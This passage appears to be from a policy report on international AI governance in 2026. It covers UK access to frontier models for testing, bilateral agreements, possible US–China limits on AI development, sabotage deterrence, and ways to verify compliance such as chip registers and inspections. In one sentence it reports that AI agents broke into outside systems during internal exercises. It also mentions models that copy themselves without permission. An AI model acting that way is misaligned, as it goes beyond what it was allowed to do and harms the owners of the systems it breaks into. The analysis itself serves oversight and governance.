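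Four days after the order, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was among "only a handful of organisations" with access to those models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The table shows how uneven its access became after that.

| Model | Date in 2026 | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Before release |
| Kimi K3 | July | Tested jointly with CAISI |
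| Mythos 5.1 | September | None at launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September | Unclear; the White House had reportedly asked both companies to wait |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | Under test while Google restricted access |

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model the British institute had not received, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States. In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic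 to withhold models from UK agency*.

A senior official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said that the US government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw a new model, and that it had followed this policy with every frontier model. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, letting fewer people use it early lowers the risk that somebody exploits those flaws. The policy still allows British tests before release if the American review ends in time.

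But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, and they also need time to repair it. Late testing is also less useful because the developer may already have settled on the safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports British concern that only Washington would review frontier models in future. Other allies were uneasy earlier. A South Korean official told MLex in July that American influence over releases had worried the leading national institutes.

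In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that UK AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. He admitted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He didn't list all the models or say whether Washington had agreed to a lasting rule. Google had also given the US government early access to Argon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, so Britain may simply have been the next government to get it.

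Britain could pass a law requiring access. The European Union has one, and its AI Office can demand information from developers and evaluate their models. But RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to share their work with the AI Office because it is a regulator. UK AISI may have seen so much of their work partly because it can't fine them. Even if a British law bound companies selling in Britain, it couldn't override an American export order.

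A promise from the US government would help more. The two governments could add a time limit to the 2024 memorandum, so that UK AISI received a model after an American review of, for example, ten days, unless a named official explained why not. The promise would still be non-binding, but British officials would know when to expect a model, and a refusal would be a visible government decision instead of unexplained silence from a company.

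British priorities may change too. In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the department that oversaw the institute and moved the institute to an AI taskforce reporting to him, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). The institute now has a more powerful backer, but it is also tied more closely to a prime minister who wants American investment and lower tariffs, and who may be unwilling to risk much goodwill for access to a model.

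### Building military AI together

Unlike rivals, who negotiate about military AI to avoid accidents, allies mostly want to build it together. In September 2026, Britain and the United States announced a partnership between their defence ministries' AI offices. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the two countries will work on systems that can operate together at sea and in the air, and on protecting critical infrastructure. The British government has published no timetable, budget or list of projects.

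Britain's agreement with Ukraine, which Burnham and President Zelenskyy signed on 24 August 2026, is more concrete. British researchers will get access to a Ukrainian database of battlefield images from thousands of cameras and sensors, according to Army Technology, and the two countries will set up a joint "AI cell". The UK government's *Joint declaration of intent* also promises "joint assurance", meaning the two sides will check together whether the systems work as intended.

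Such a partnership could make military AI safer through assurance. If a British engineer finds that a targeting program mistakes ambulances for army trucks, Ukraine can correct it, and both countries have a strong reason to admit the fault. But the declaration's main aim is to get new weapons into use faster, and a team under pressure from the front may accept the result of a test that it would otherwise have repeated.

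### Other pairs

The American deals follow a common pattern. The United States signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and South Korea in October 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between The Government of the United States of America* (2026), its agreement with Sweden, opens in almost the same words as the American agreement with Britain. Britain's agreements with Canada and Singapore are narrower and deal mainly with safety research. In the table, "none known" means that neither government is known to have announced a result from that agreement.

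| Pair | Date and form | Safety or military content | Trade and investment content | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Japan | October 2025, memorandum | AI institutes to cooperate on measurement and standards | Exports of AI technology; joint research | None known on testing |
| US–South Korea | October 2025, memorandum | AI institutes to cooperate on measurement and standards | Exports of AI technology; joint research | None known on testing |
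| US–Singapore | October 2023, joint statement | A group on AI governance; comparison of the two countries' voluntary safety frameworks | Wider cooperation on technology | Comparison published; joint Llama 3.1 test in 2024 |
| UK–Canada | May 2024, partnership between governments | Shared expertise, staff exchanges and joint research | Little or none | Canada's institute joined a British-led research fund in 2025 |
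| UK–Singapore | November 2024, memorandum | Joint research and work on testing standards | Little or none | Joint tests of AI agents in 2025, with other countries |
| China–France | May 2024, joint declaration | Support for safe and trustworthy AI and for a UN role | Support for innovation | China joined the 2025 Paris summit and signed its declaration |
| China–Russia | May 2024, joint statement | Regular consultations on AI | Cooperation on open-source technology; opposition to Western restrictions | None known on testing |

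In this small group, agreements devoted to safety have a better record than broader ones. Britain and Canada have funded the same research, and Britain and Singapore have tested AI agents together. The Japanese and South Korean agreements are newer and cover many subjects, so the absence of a published test doesn't prove that their clauses on AI institutes have no practical effect. Several of the joint tests also took place through the international network of institutes, so they can't be attributed entirely to bilateral agreements.

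Agreements that cross political blocs have produced meetings and statements but no known test of a model. France wanted China at the Paris summit in February 2025, and China came and signed the final declaration, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. That was a diplomatic success for France and China, but neither country learned from it what the other's models could do. China and the United Kingdom were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, along with the European Union, but it created no testing programme between the two.

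Chinese and Russian officials discussed the military use of AI in Beijing in February 2024, but the two countries' joint statement that May was more about resisting American technology controls than about the dangers of AI. Russia has no model near the frontier, so it has little to offer Chinese testers, and both governments would be reluctant to expose the weaknesses of their military systems even to a close partner. Britain also has few frontier models, but it has helped American developers by finding faults in their models.

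## Limits on building and spreading dangerous systems

None of the arrangements described so far obliges a government to stop anyone from building or publishing a dangerous model. Even the British and American institutes, which test models together, can only report what they find. Two rival states could promise each other more, and the table lists six possible promises, in hypothetical wording, from least to most demanding.

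| Promise | Possible wording | Who must carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists | "Each side shall require developers to protect the weights of listed models and to check who uses them for biology or hacking." | Developers, data centres, security agencies |
| Exchange test methods | "Each side shall give the other its written procedure for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons." | AI institutes, with developers' advice |
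| Require tests at home | "Each side shall prohibit the release of a listed model until an independent tester has examined it." | Legislators or regulators, then developers |
| Ban named uses or behaviours | "Each side shall make it a crime to develop a biological weapon with AI, and shall prohibit models that copy themselves without permission." | Police, armed forces, developers |
| Cap training compute | "Each side shall prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP." | Developers, owners of chips, inspectors |
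| Slow or halt development | "Neither side shall allow the training of a model more capable than those in Annex A until both agree." | Every frontier developer, including state laboratories |

### Keeping models from criminals

A thief who copies a closed model's weights escapes the developer's monitoring and can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. To prevent theft, a developer can limit how many employees can access the weights, restrict how much data can leave the servers and log every access. It also has to check its customers, because a criminal with a valid account can misuse the model without stealing the weights.

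This is the easiest of the six promises to make. Developers would do much of what it requires anyway, because model weights are among their most valuable possessions, and keeping the promise puts neither country behind the other. But the promise leaves each government free to steal the other's models, and neither is likely to give up that option.

Open release is a bigger problem than theft because anyone can download an open model. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, an openly released Chinese model, refused requests for help making biological weapons less reliably than American models did. A government could require developers to offer a powerful model only through their own servers for six months before publishing its weights, so that defenders could first repair the security flaws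 the model could find. Chinese companies would lose some of the foreign users whom open models attract, and a developer in a third country could publish an equally capable model during the delay.

### Exchanging test methods

In a July 2026 Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the official dialogue should go no further than this for now. They adopt the "parallel" action recommended by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each government would explain how it tests models and adopt whatever it found useful from the other, without asking for anything in return. Such an arrangement can survive a quarrel because neither side's safeguards depend on the other's.

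MacCarthy and Schonander reject two more ambitious agendas. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, wanted agreements that put some constraints on Chinese development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Triolo suggested that the governments define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might come later, after the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

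Singer, writing for Carnegie, also starts with testing, which he compares to crash tests for cars. He would let the two sides discuss how to organise a "red team", a group of testers who try to make a model misbehave, but would not let them share specialised biological knowledge or explain the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. He also rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety measures.

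A written procedure could still usefully state how many testers took part, how long they had, whether they tried the model without its safeguards and which result counted as a failure. These details would not help anybody build a weapon, but Chinese and American engineers could use them to spot faults in each other's tests, such as a test that lasted only three days. China also has testing experience to share. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has tested models for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his own company's.

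The main risk is revealing too much. Another problem, described in the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, is that neither government has an institution that combines technical testing with authority over national security and access to the top leaders. Even a good procedure could therefore be left to experts who can't make any company use it. Developers in third countries could also ignore it, although the institutes could help them by publishing the parts that are safe to share.

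### Requiring tests at home

Abiri argues in Caixin that incident notices help only after something has gone wrong, so he wants the dialogue to move on to developers' duties before they release a system. He adds that an idea that is now American policy is an obstacle to this.

China already has part of such a rule. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. The assessments deal largely with forbidden content, but regulators could add tests for biological and cyber dangers fairly easily. The United States would need a statute to impose a general duty to test. Developers in both countries would have to pay for the tests and delay some releases, which would hurt small companies most.

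A rule about release would also miss some of the worst incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health portal during internal exercises, possibly weeks before any pre-release test. To close this gap, Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside each company with "employee-like access", check its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September.

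Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined an American law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent fully automated AI development, and would control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. The United States and China could each pass the first three requirements without agreeing on the speed limits or the broader pacing. Neither would have to admit the other's evaluators, but each would then have to trust the other's supervision.

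Open models need a different test from closed ones. A tester might approve a model because it refuses to discuss viruses, but if the developer publishes the weights, a user can remove that refusal with some retraining. Testers should therefore measure what an open model knows without its safeguards. A developer in a third country might skip testing. The United States and China could keep that developer's product out of their shops and offices, but would find it much harder to stop people from downloading the weights.

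### Banning named uses and behaviours

Before the September summit, Amodei hoped that Trump and Xi would ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to *Silly* (2026), a critical post on the blog A Plebe's Site. The governments' announcements contained no such ban.

Both countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which already forbids them to develop these weapons by any method. A new ban would therefore barely change what the two states themselves may do. It could add domestic duties, such as requiring developers to train their models to refuse dangerous requests and having police pursue people who get around the refusals. The drawbacks would be modest, though models would also refuse to help some legitimate biologists.

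A Plebe's Site calls Amodei's hope "national suicide", because the United States might not detect a secret Chinese programme until China used the weapon. This is a fair objection to relying on the ban for protection against the Chinese state, but it has less force against a ban on private misuse, which each government would enforce for its own safety. Trump may also find this subject easier than most, since he told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of an AI verification system.

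China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests extending the principle of human control over nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse. The principle fits these threats only loosely, because it is meant to prevent a machine from acting without a person, and a terrorist who designs a virus with a chatbot is fully in control. A promise to limit access to dangerous AI help would fit the problem better.

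Bans on behaviour are harder to write. Software engineers often let an AI agent start several copies of itself to share a large job, so a ban on all copying would prohibit normal work. The rule would have to cover only copying to computers the agent has no permission to use, and developers would have to show in tests that their models don't do this. A ban on using AI for cyberattacks would be harder still, because both governments' intelligence agencies would have to obey it.

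Once a capable model is openly available, enforcing a ban on its misuse depends on ordinary policing. Police have to find each offender, and a country that doesn't prosecute offenders becomes a refuge for them.

### Capping training compute

The most detailed proposal for a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Its researchers want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence until it is safe to do so. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting developers train freely below 10²² FLOP, requiring approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

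| Model | Estimated training compute | Could a developer train it again under the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No, four times too large |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No, five times too large |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No, 20 times too large |

People could continue using existing models, but nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would reach the lower threshold in roughly a week and the upper one in about two years. The limit would therefore allow small projects but make training a secret frontier model very slow.

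A fixed cap on training compute becomes weaker as training methods improve. GPT-4 used 20 times the compute the cap allows. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a developer could have trained an equally capable model within the cap about 2.7 years after GPT-4 (3^2.7 ≈ 20), and better ones every year after that.

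For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or secret training easier to hide. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and allow only approved methods in monitored training runs. Narrow systems such as self-driving cars would remain legal. In the United States, a ban on publishing research would probably also face a constitutional challenge on free speech grounds.

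The researchers acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might reveal secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify this, but say that governments don't yet have the political will. A reader who puts the chance much lower, or who expects a short pause to be enough, has good reason to reject the plan.

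Earlier proposals would have let one institution exceed the limit. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Bilge for a joint laboratory to build all models above 10²³ FLOP, and one by Miotti and Wasil for a multinational consortium to build all those above 10²⁴. In *Taking control* (2023), the consortium would also revise the threshold as methods improved. A joint laboratory gives states an incentive to join, but the United States and China would have to share the world's most powerful model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) focuses on how to stop large training runs, using a "Compute Pause Button" made up of licences, export controls and hardware locks.

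Openly released models leave a gap in any cap on training, because people could keep every model published before the agreement and get more out of it by letting it compute for longer on each question. Scher and colleagues admit that this kind of progress could undermine their plan. In November 2025 they judged that the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but developers have since had another year to find ways of doing more with less training.

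### Slowing or halting development together

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no single company can risk slowing down alone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, so governments could grant the request by funding research and postpone any decision about slowing down.

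Amodei's plan begins with the embedded evaluators, continues with coordination among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt to coordinate with China. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the last part has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own successors. His model is the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile forces.

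Amodei doesn't seem to want the top level now. In November he wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Neither the letter nor the essay specifies what a government would have to enforce. A government could set a minimum interval between new models, but a developer might then make each model a larger advance. It could also limit the chips used for research, though a better algorithm would get more out of the same chips. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he prefers "pacing" to "pausing".

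*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a more workable version. It would set a threshold in advance for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and chips from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing models. Companies could keep earning money, so they would have less reason to resist. The researchers are not sure that even this would do more good than harm.

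Part of the burden of a general slowdown would fall on people who never agreed to it. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an attack on the letter, asks whether a man with advanced cancer should be told that his treatment is banned because it exceeds the pace set by an international committee. It also predicts that only the United States would keep its word.

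China has its own reason to refuse. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. To Beijing, this looks like an offer for both countries to slow down while China stays behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that China won't agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes that Washington should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A threat might get China to negotiate, but it doesn't make second place more attractive, so a lasting agreement would probably also have to offer China something.

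The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, asked for much less. It wanted the two governments to discuss loss of control at the September talks and to begin discussing the speed of development, but it did not expect a treaty. The governments' announcements that month mention risks but not the speed of development.

A halt is also the commitment that outsiders could most easily exploit. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Open models would help that developer, which could start from the best published weights.

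### Threatening sabotage instead

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states could restrain each other without making any commitments. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would disable its AI project. They might start with spying and covert interference in training runs, and go on to cyberattacks on power supplies or, as a last resort, attacks on data centres. A state that expected this would not try for dominance.

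The plan also includes some cooperation. To keep sabotage from turning into war, states would explain their escalation steps in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. Governments would also track advanced chips and keep both the chips and model weights from terrorists. Rivals could do most of this in parallel, though a state that opens its data centres will want its rival to do the same.

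Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND think tank questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A state can retaliate for a nuclear attack after it happens, but sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes its project. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the point at which states would have to act was unclear and might come too late.

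The threat of sabotage also gives each side a reason to hide its best work, for example by spreading it across several sites or moving it underground. Its rival would then have to rely more on guesswork, and could mistakenly bomb a data centre used only to answer customers' questions. Sabotage also cannot recall an openly released model. It would work best against a small country with one large data centre, where the United States and China could act together. Similarly, the MIRI draft would let members disrupt a project outside the agreement if diplomacy and sanctions had failed.

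Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risks through their company Gladstone AI, expect Trump and Xi to agree on a slowdown only after an AI accident has killed people. They want the United States to prepare the means of enforcing a slowdown before then. They expect neither a treaty nor a stable balance of threats. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to approve it.

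### What the two governments accept

Within three days of Amodei's September essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", The New Indian Express reports. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". These remarks rule out a cap or a halt for now, but not the first two promises, since Bessent proposed keeping models from non-state groups and sharing test methods. The administration prefers voluntary commitments for domestic testing. Trump's announcement of "joint guardrails" in November could in theory mean any of the six promises.

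China's leaders say that AI must remain under human control, and they want an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, to help govern it. That principle is compatible with every promise in the table but doesn't commit China to any of them. China regulates its own companies more readily than the United States does, but it distrusts American proposals for limits. The state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

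Some American critics distrust any such limits just as much. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose ability that depends on chips, factories, talent and energy. They believe China would gain if other countries slowed down while it tried to speed up. Their argument is strongest against a cap or a halt, and has little bearing on a promise to guard model weights or exchange test procedures, because neither would limit any country's industry.

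### From two countries to many

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how two rivals can write an agreement that most of the world later joins. In August 1965 the United States put a draft before a disarmament conference in Geneva, and a month later the Soviet Union offered its own at the United Nations. They disagreed mainly about an American plan to share control of nuclear weapons with NATO allies, including West Germany. The United States eventually dropped the plan, and the two governments agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, though American weapons could stay in Europe under American control.

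On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They left the article on inspections blank, partly because European countries that already inspected one another's nuclear plants wanted to keep their own system. The two countries supplied the missing text in January 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons had meanwhile demanded something in return, and the final treaty strengthened their right to peaceful nuclear technology and obliged the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. It opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970.

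Washington and Beijing could likewise settle the hardest questions first, then let others amend the text. They would also have to deal with allies early, since a ban on transferring powerful models, for example, might stop the United States from giving one to British testers. In the MIRI draft, the two countries would form an executive council that could later admit others. States that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that refused might face sanctions. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty but proposes a worldwide agreement from the start.

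Less demanding promises could spread without a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that US–China talks could grow into a network of specialist regulators who meet regularly but can't bind anyone. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which Bill Bishop wrote with the help of GPT-6 Astra, proposes that the two governments try out narrow understandings and offer the successful ones to other countries. This approach suits test procedures and incident forms, which become more useful as more countries adopt them.

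Amodei would begin with a coalition of democracies, but the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that an AI-designed disease would threaten members and non-members alike. A group of only the United States and China would have the same weakness. Other countries may also object to a deal that permanently leaves the two leaders with the best models. Non-nuclear states accepted a similar inequality in 1968, but many still complain that the nuclear powers haven't disarmed.

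Limits on compute would be easiest to extend to more countries, because only a few companies make advanced chips and the equipment to produce them. Limits on open models would be hardest to extend, because the models spread without factories or shipments. Some countries will stay out of any agreement. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear device in 1974, four years after the treaty took effect. A country that stayed out of an AI agreement could start from model weights that anyone can download.

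## Verification: how each side could check the other

A government that held back its AI developers would want evidence that its rival was doing the same. It could accept milder promises, such as exchanging test methods, with little evidence. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

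### What leaves a trace

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them, a great deal of electricity, hundreds of skilled people and heavy data traffic between the chips. Inspectors could look for any of these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND think tank, reduces the task to asking whether the developer has described its computing truthfully, whether the work it described obeys the rules, whether it is using the same data centres for anything else, and whether it has secret data centres. A verification scheme has to answer all four questions well, because a cheat will exploit the one that inspectors are worst at answering.

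The paper describes six "layers" of verification: security features inside chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. In principle, a state could use any one of them to answer all four questions. States could start using the last three soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

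The table covers these layers and some simpler methods. The times in the last column come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which assumes that governments strongly want an agreement.

| Method | What it can detect | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Little beyond what is visible from above | In use; under a year to apply |
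| Chip register | Chips missing from their declared site | Who owns computing power, and where | Under a year |
| Site inspection | Wrong number or type of chips, tampering | Layout and security of the site | Under a year for counting chips |
| Chips that report their location | Chips moved to another region | Approximate location | Two to four years |
| Network recorders | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Code and data, if the recordings leak | Designs only |
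| Re-running samples of training | False accounts of a training run | Weights, code and data, if the checking computer leaks | Small experiments; no computer that both sides trust |
| Security features inside new chips | What each chip computed | Anything on the chip, if someone breaks the security | Three to five years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that many people know about | Whatever the person knows | Could start soon |

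### Looking from outside

A state can study satellite images without anyone's permission. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment, because a building full of AI chips gives off far more heat than an ordinary building of the same size. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling towers or chillers, but fits in a building of 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have such equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a supermarket or a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

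Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW. The evidence for this figure is thin, since it comes from one piece of software that recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a state that deliberately hides a site may be able to conceal a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

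Suppose the two governments ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. In a large run, an H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a developer who wanted to reach the cap in that time would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

These chips would draw about 29 MW, nearly three times the detection limit. A single site of that size would probably show up in satellite images, but analysts couldn't tell from the images what it was for. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Bitcoin mines and aluminium smelters also use a lot of power around the clock, so analysts would end up with a list of sites to ask about.

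A developer could also cheat with a smaller site by training for longer. Over 300 days, the same run needs about 9,600 chips and draws just under 10 MW. The developer could instead divide the chips among ten sites of 3 MW each. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to improve, which is one reason they would track chips rather than search for buildings.

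Better algorithms cause a more lasting problem because they shrink the training run needed to reach a given ability. MIRI's draft treaty assumes that the compute required falls by a factor of three each year.

| Years after the cap begins | Compute needed for the same ability | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9,600 | 10 MW |
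| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,100 | 1 MW |

The governments could lower the cap each year to keep pace, but by the third year their analysts would be looking for sites that resemble supermarkets. MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have this problem from the start, because a run of that size needs only about 290 chips for 100 days. Satellites would be nearly useless for enforcing that cap, so MIRI relies on controlling the chips.

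### Keeping track of chips

Chips are easier to track from the factory than to find later. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A register would give each chip a unique number, and its owner would report its location and any buyer. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) proposes that states also report the machines that make chips. Inspectors could then check a random sample of chips against the register.

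China also makes its own AI chips, so the register would have to cover Chinese factories, and the United States would need a way to check them. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking is technically sufficient for new chips, but they don't examine how either country would check the other's policing of its own industry.

Millions of chips are already in use. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. If each matched an H100, they would be enough for more than 30 of the 29,000-chip runs at once. Nobody suggests that one government has hidden them all, but a register that starts with such a gap can't rule out a secret project.

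The enforcement of American export controls shows how slowly investigators trace missing chips. In 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and its agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with the Singapore police. The case has since become a criminal investigation, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A November 2026 rule on remote access requires foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users, but chip tracking was still a proposal before the Senate.

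Servers in known places could also estimate a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. If someone extracts the key, another machine at the declared address can answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would protect their keys against a government with physical access to them.

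China is also unlikely to accept a location-tracking feature that an American company designed alone. In July 2025, after American politicians had called for such tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chips it sold in China contained a "backdoor". Nvidia said they did not.

### Visiting the sites

Inspectors at a data centre can count the chips, read their serial numbers and install cameras to show whether anyone moves the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) also describes visits to chip factories and "challenge inspections", which one side can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention already provides for challenge inspections.

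Inspectors needn't visit everything. Suppose a country declares 100 sites, five of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors choose 20 at random. The chance that they miss all five is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32,

so they visit at least one offender with a probability of about 0.68. With a fresh random choice the next year, the chance over the two years rises to about 0.90. To reach 95 per cent in a single year, they would have to visit 45 sites.

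These odds would probably deter a government that feared being caught, but they depend on generous assumptions. Inspectors must recognise violations at the sites they visit, and if they notice only half of them, the probability of detection falls from 0.68 to 0.41. If a government concentrates its cheating at one site, there is an 80 per cent chance that inspectors will not visit that site that year. Inspectors who choose randomly among declared sites will also never find an undeclared one.

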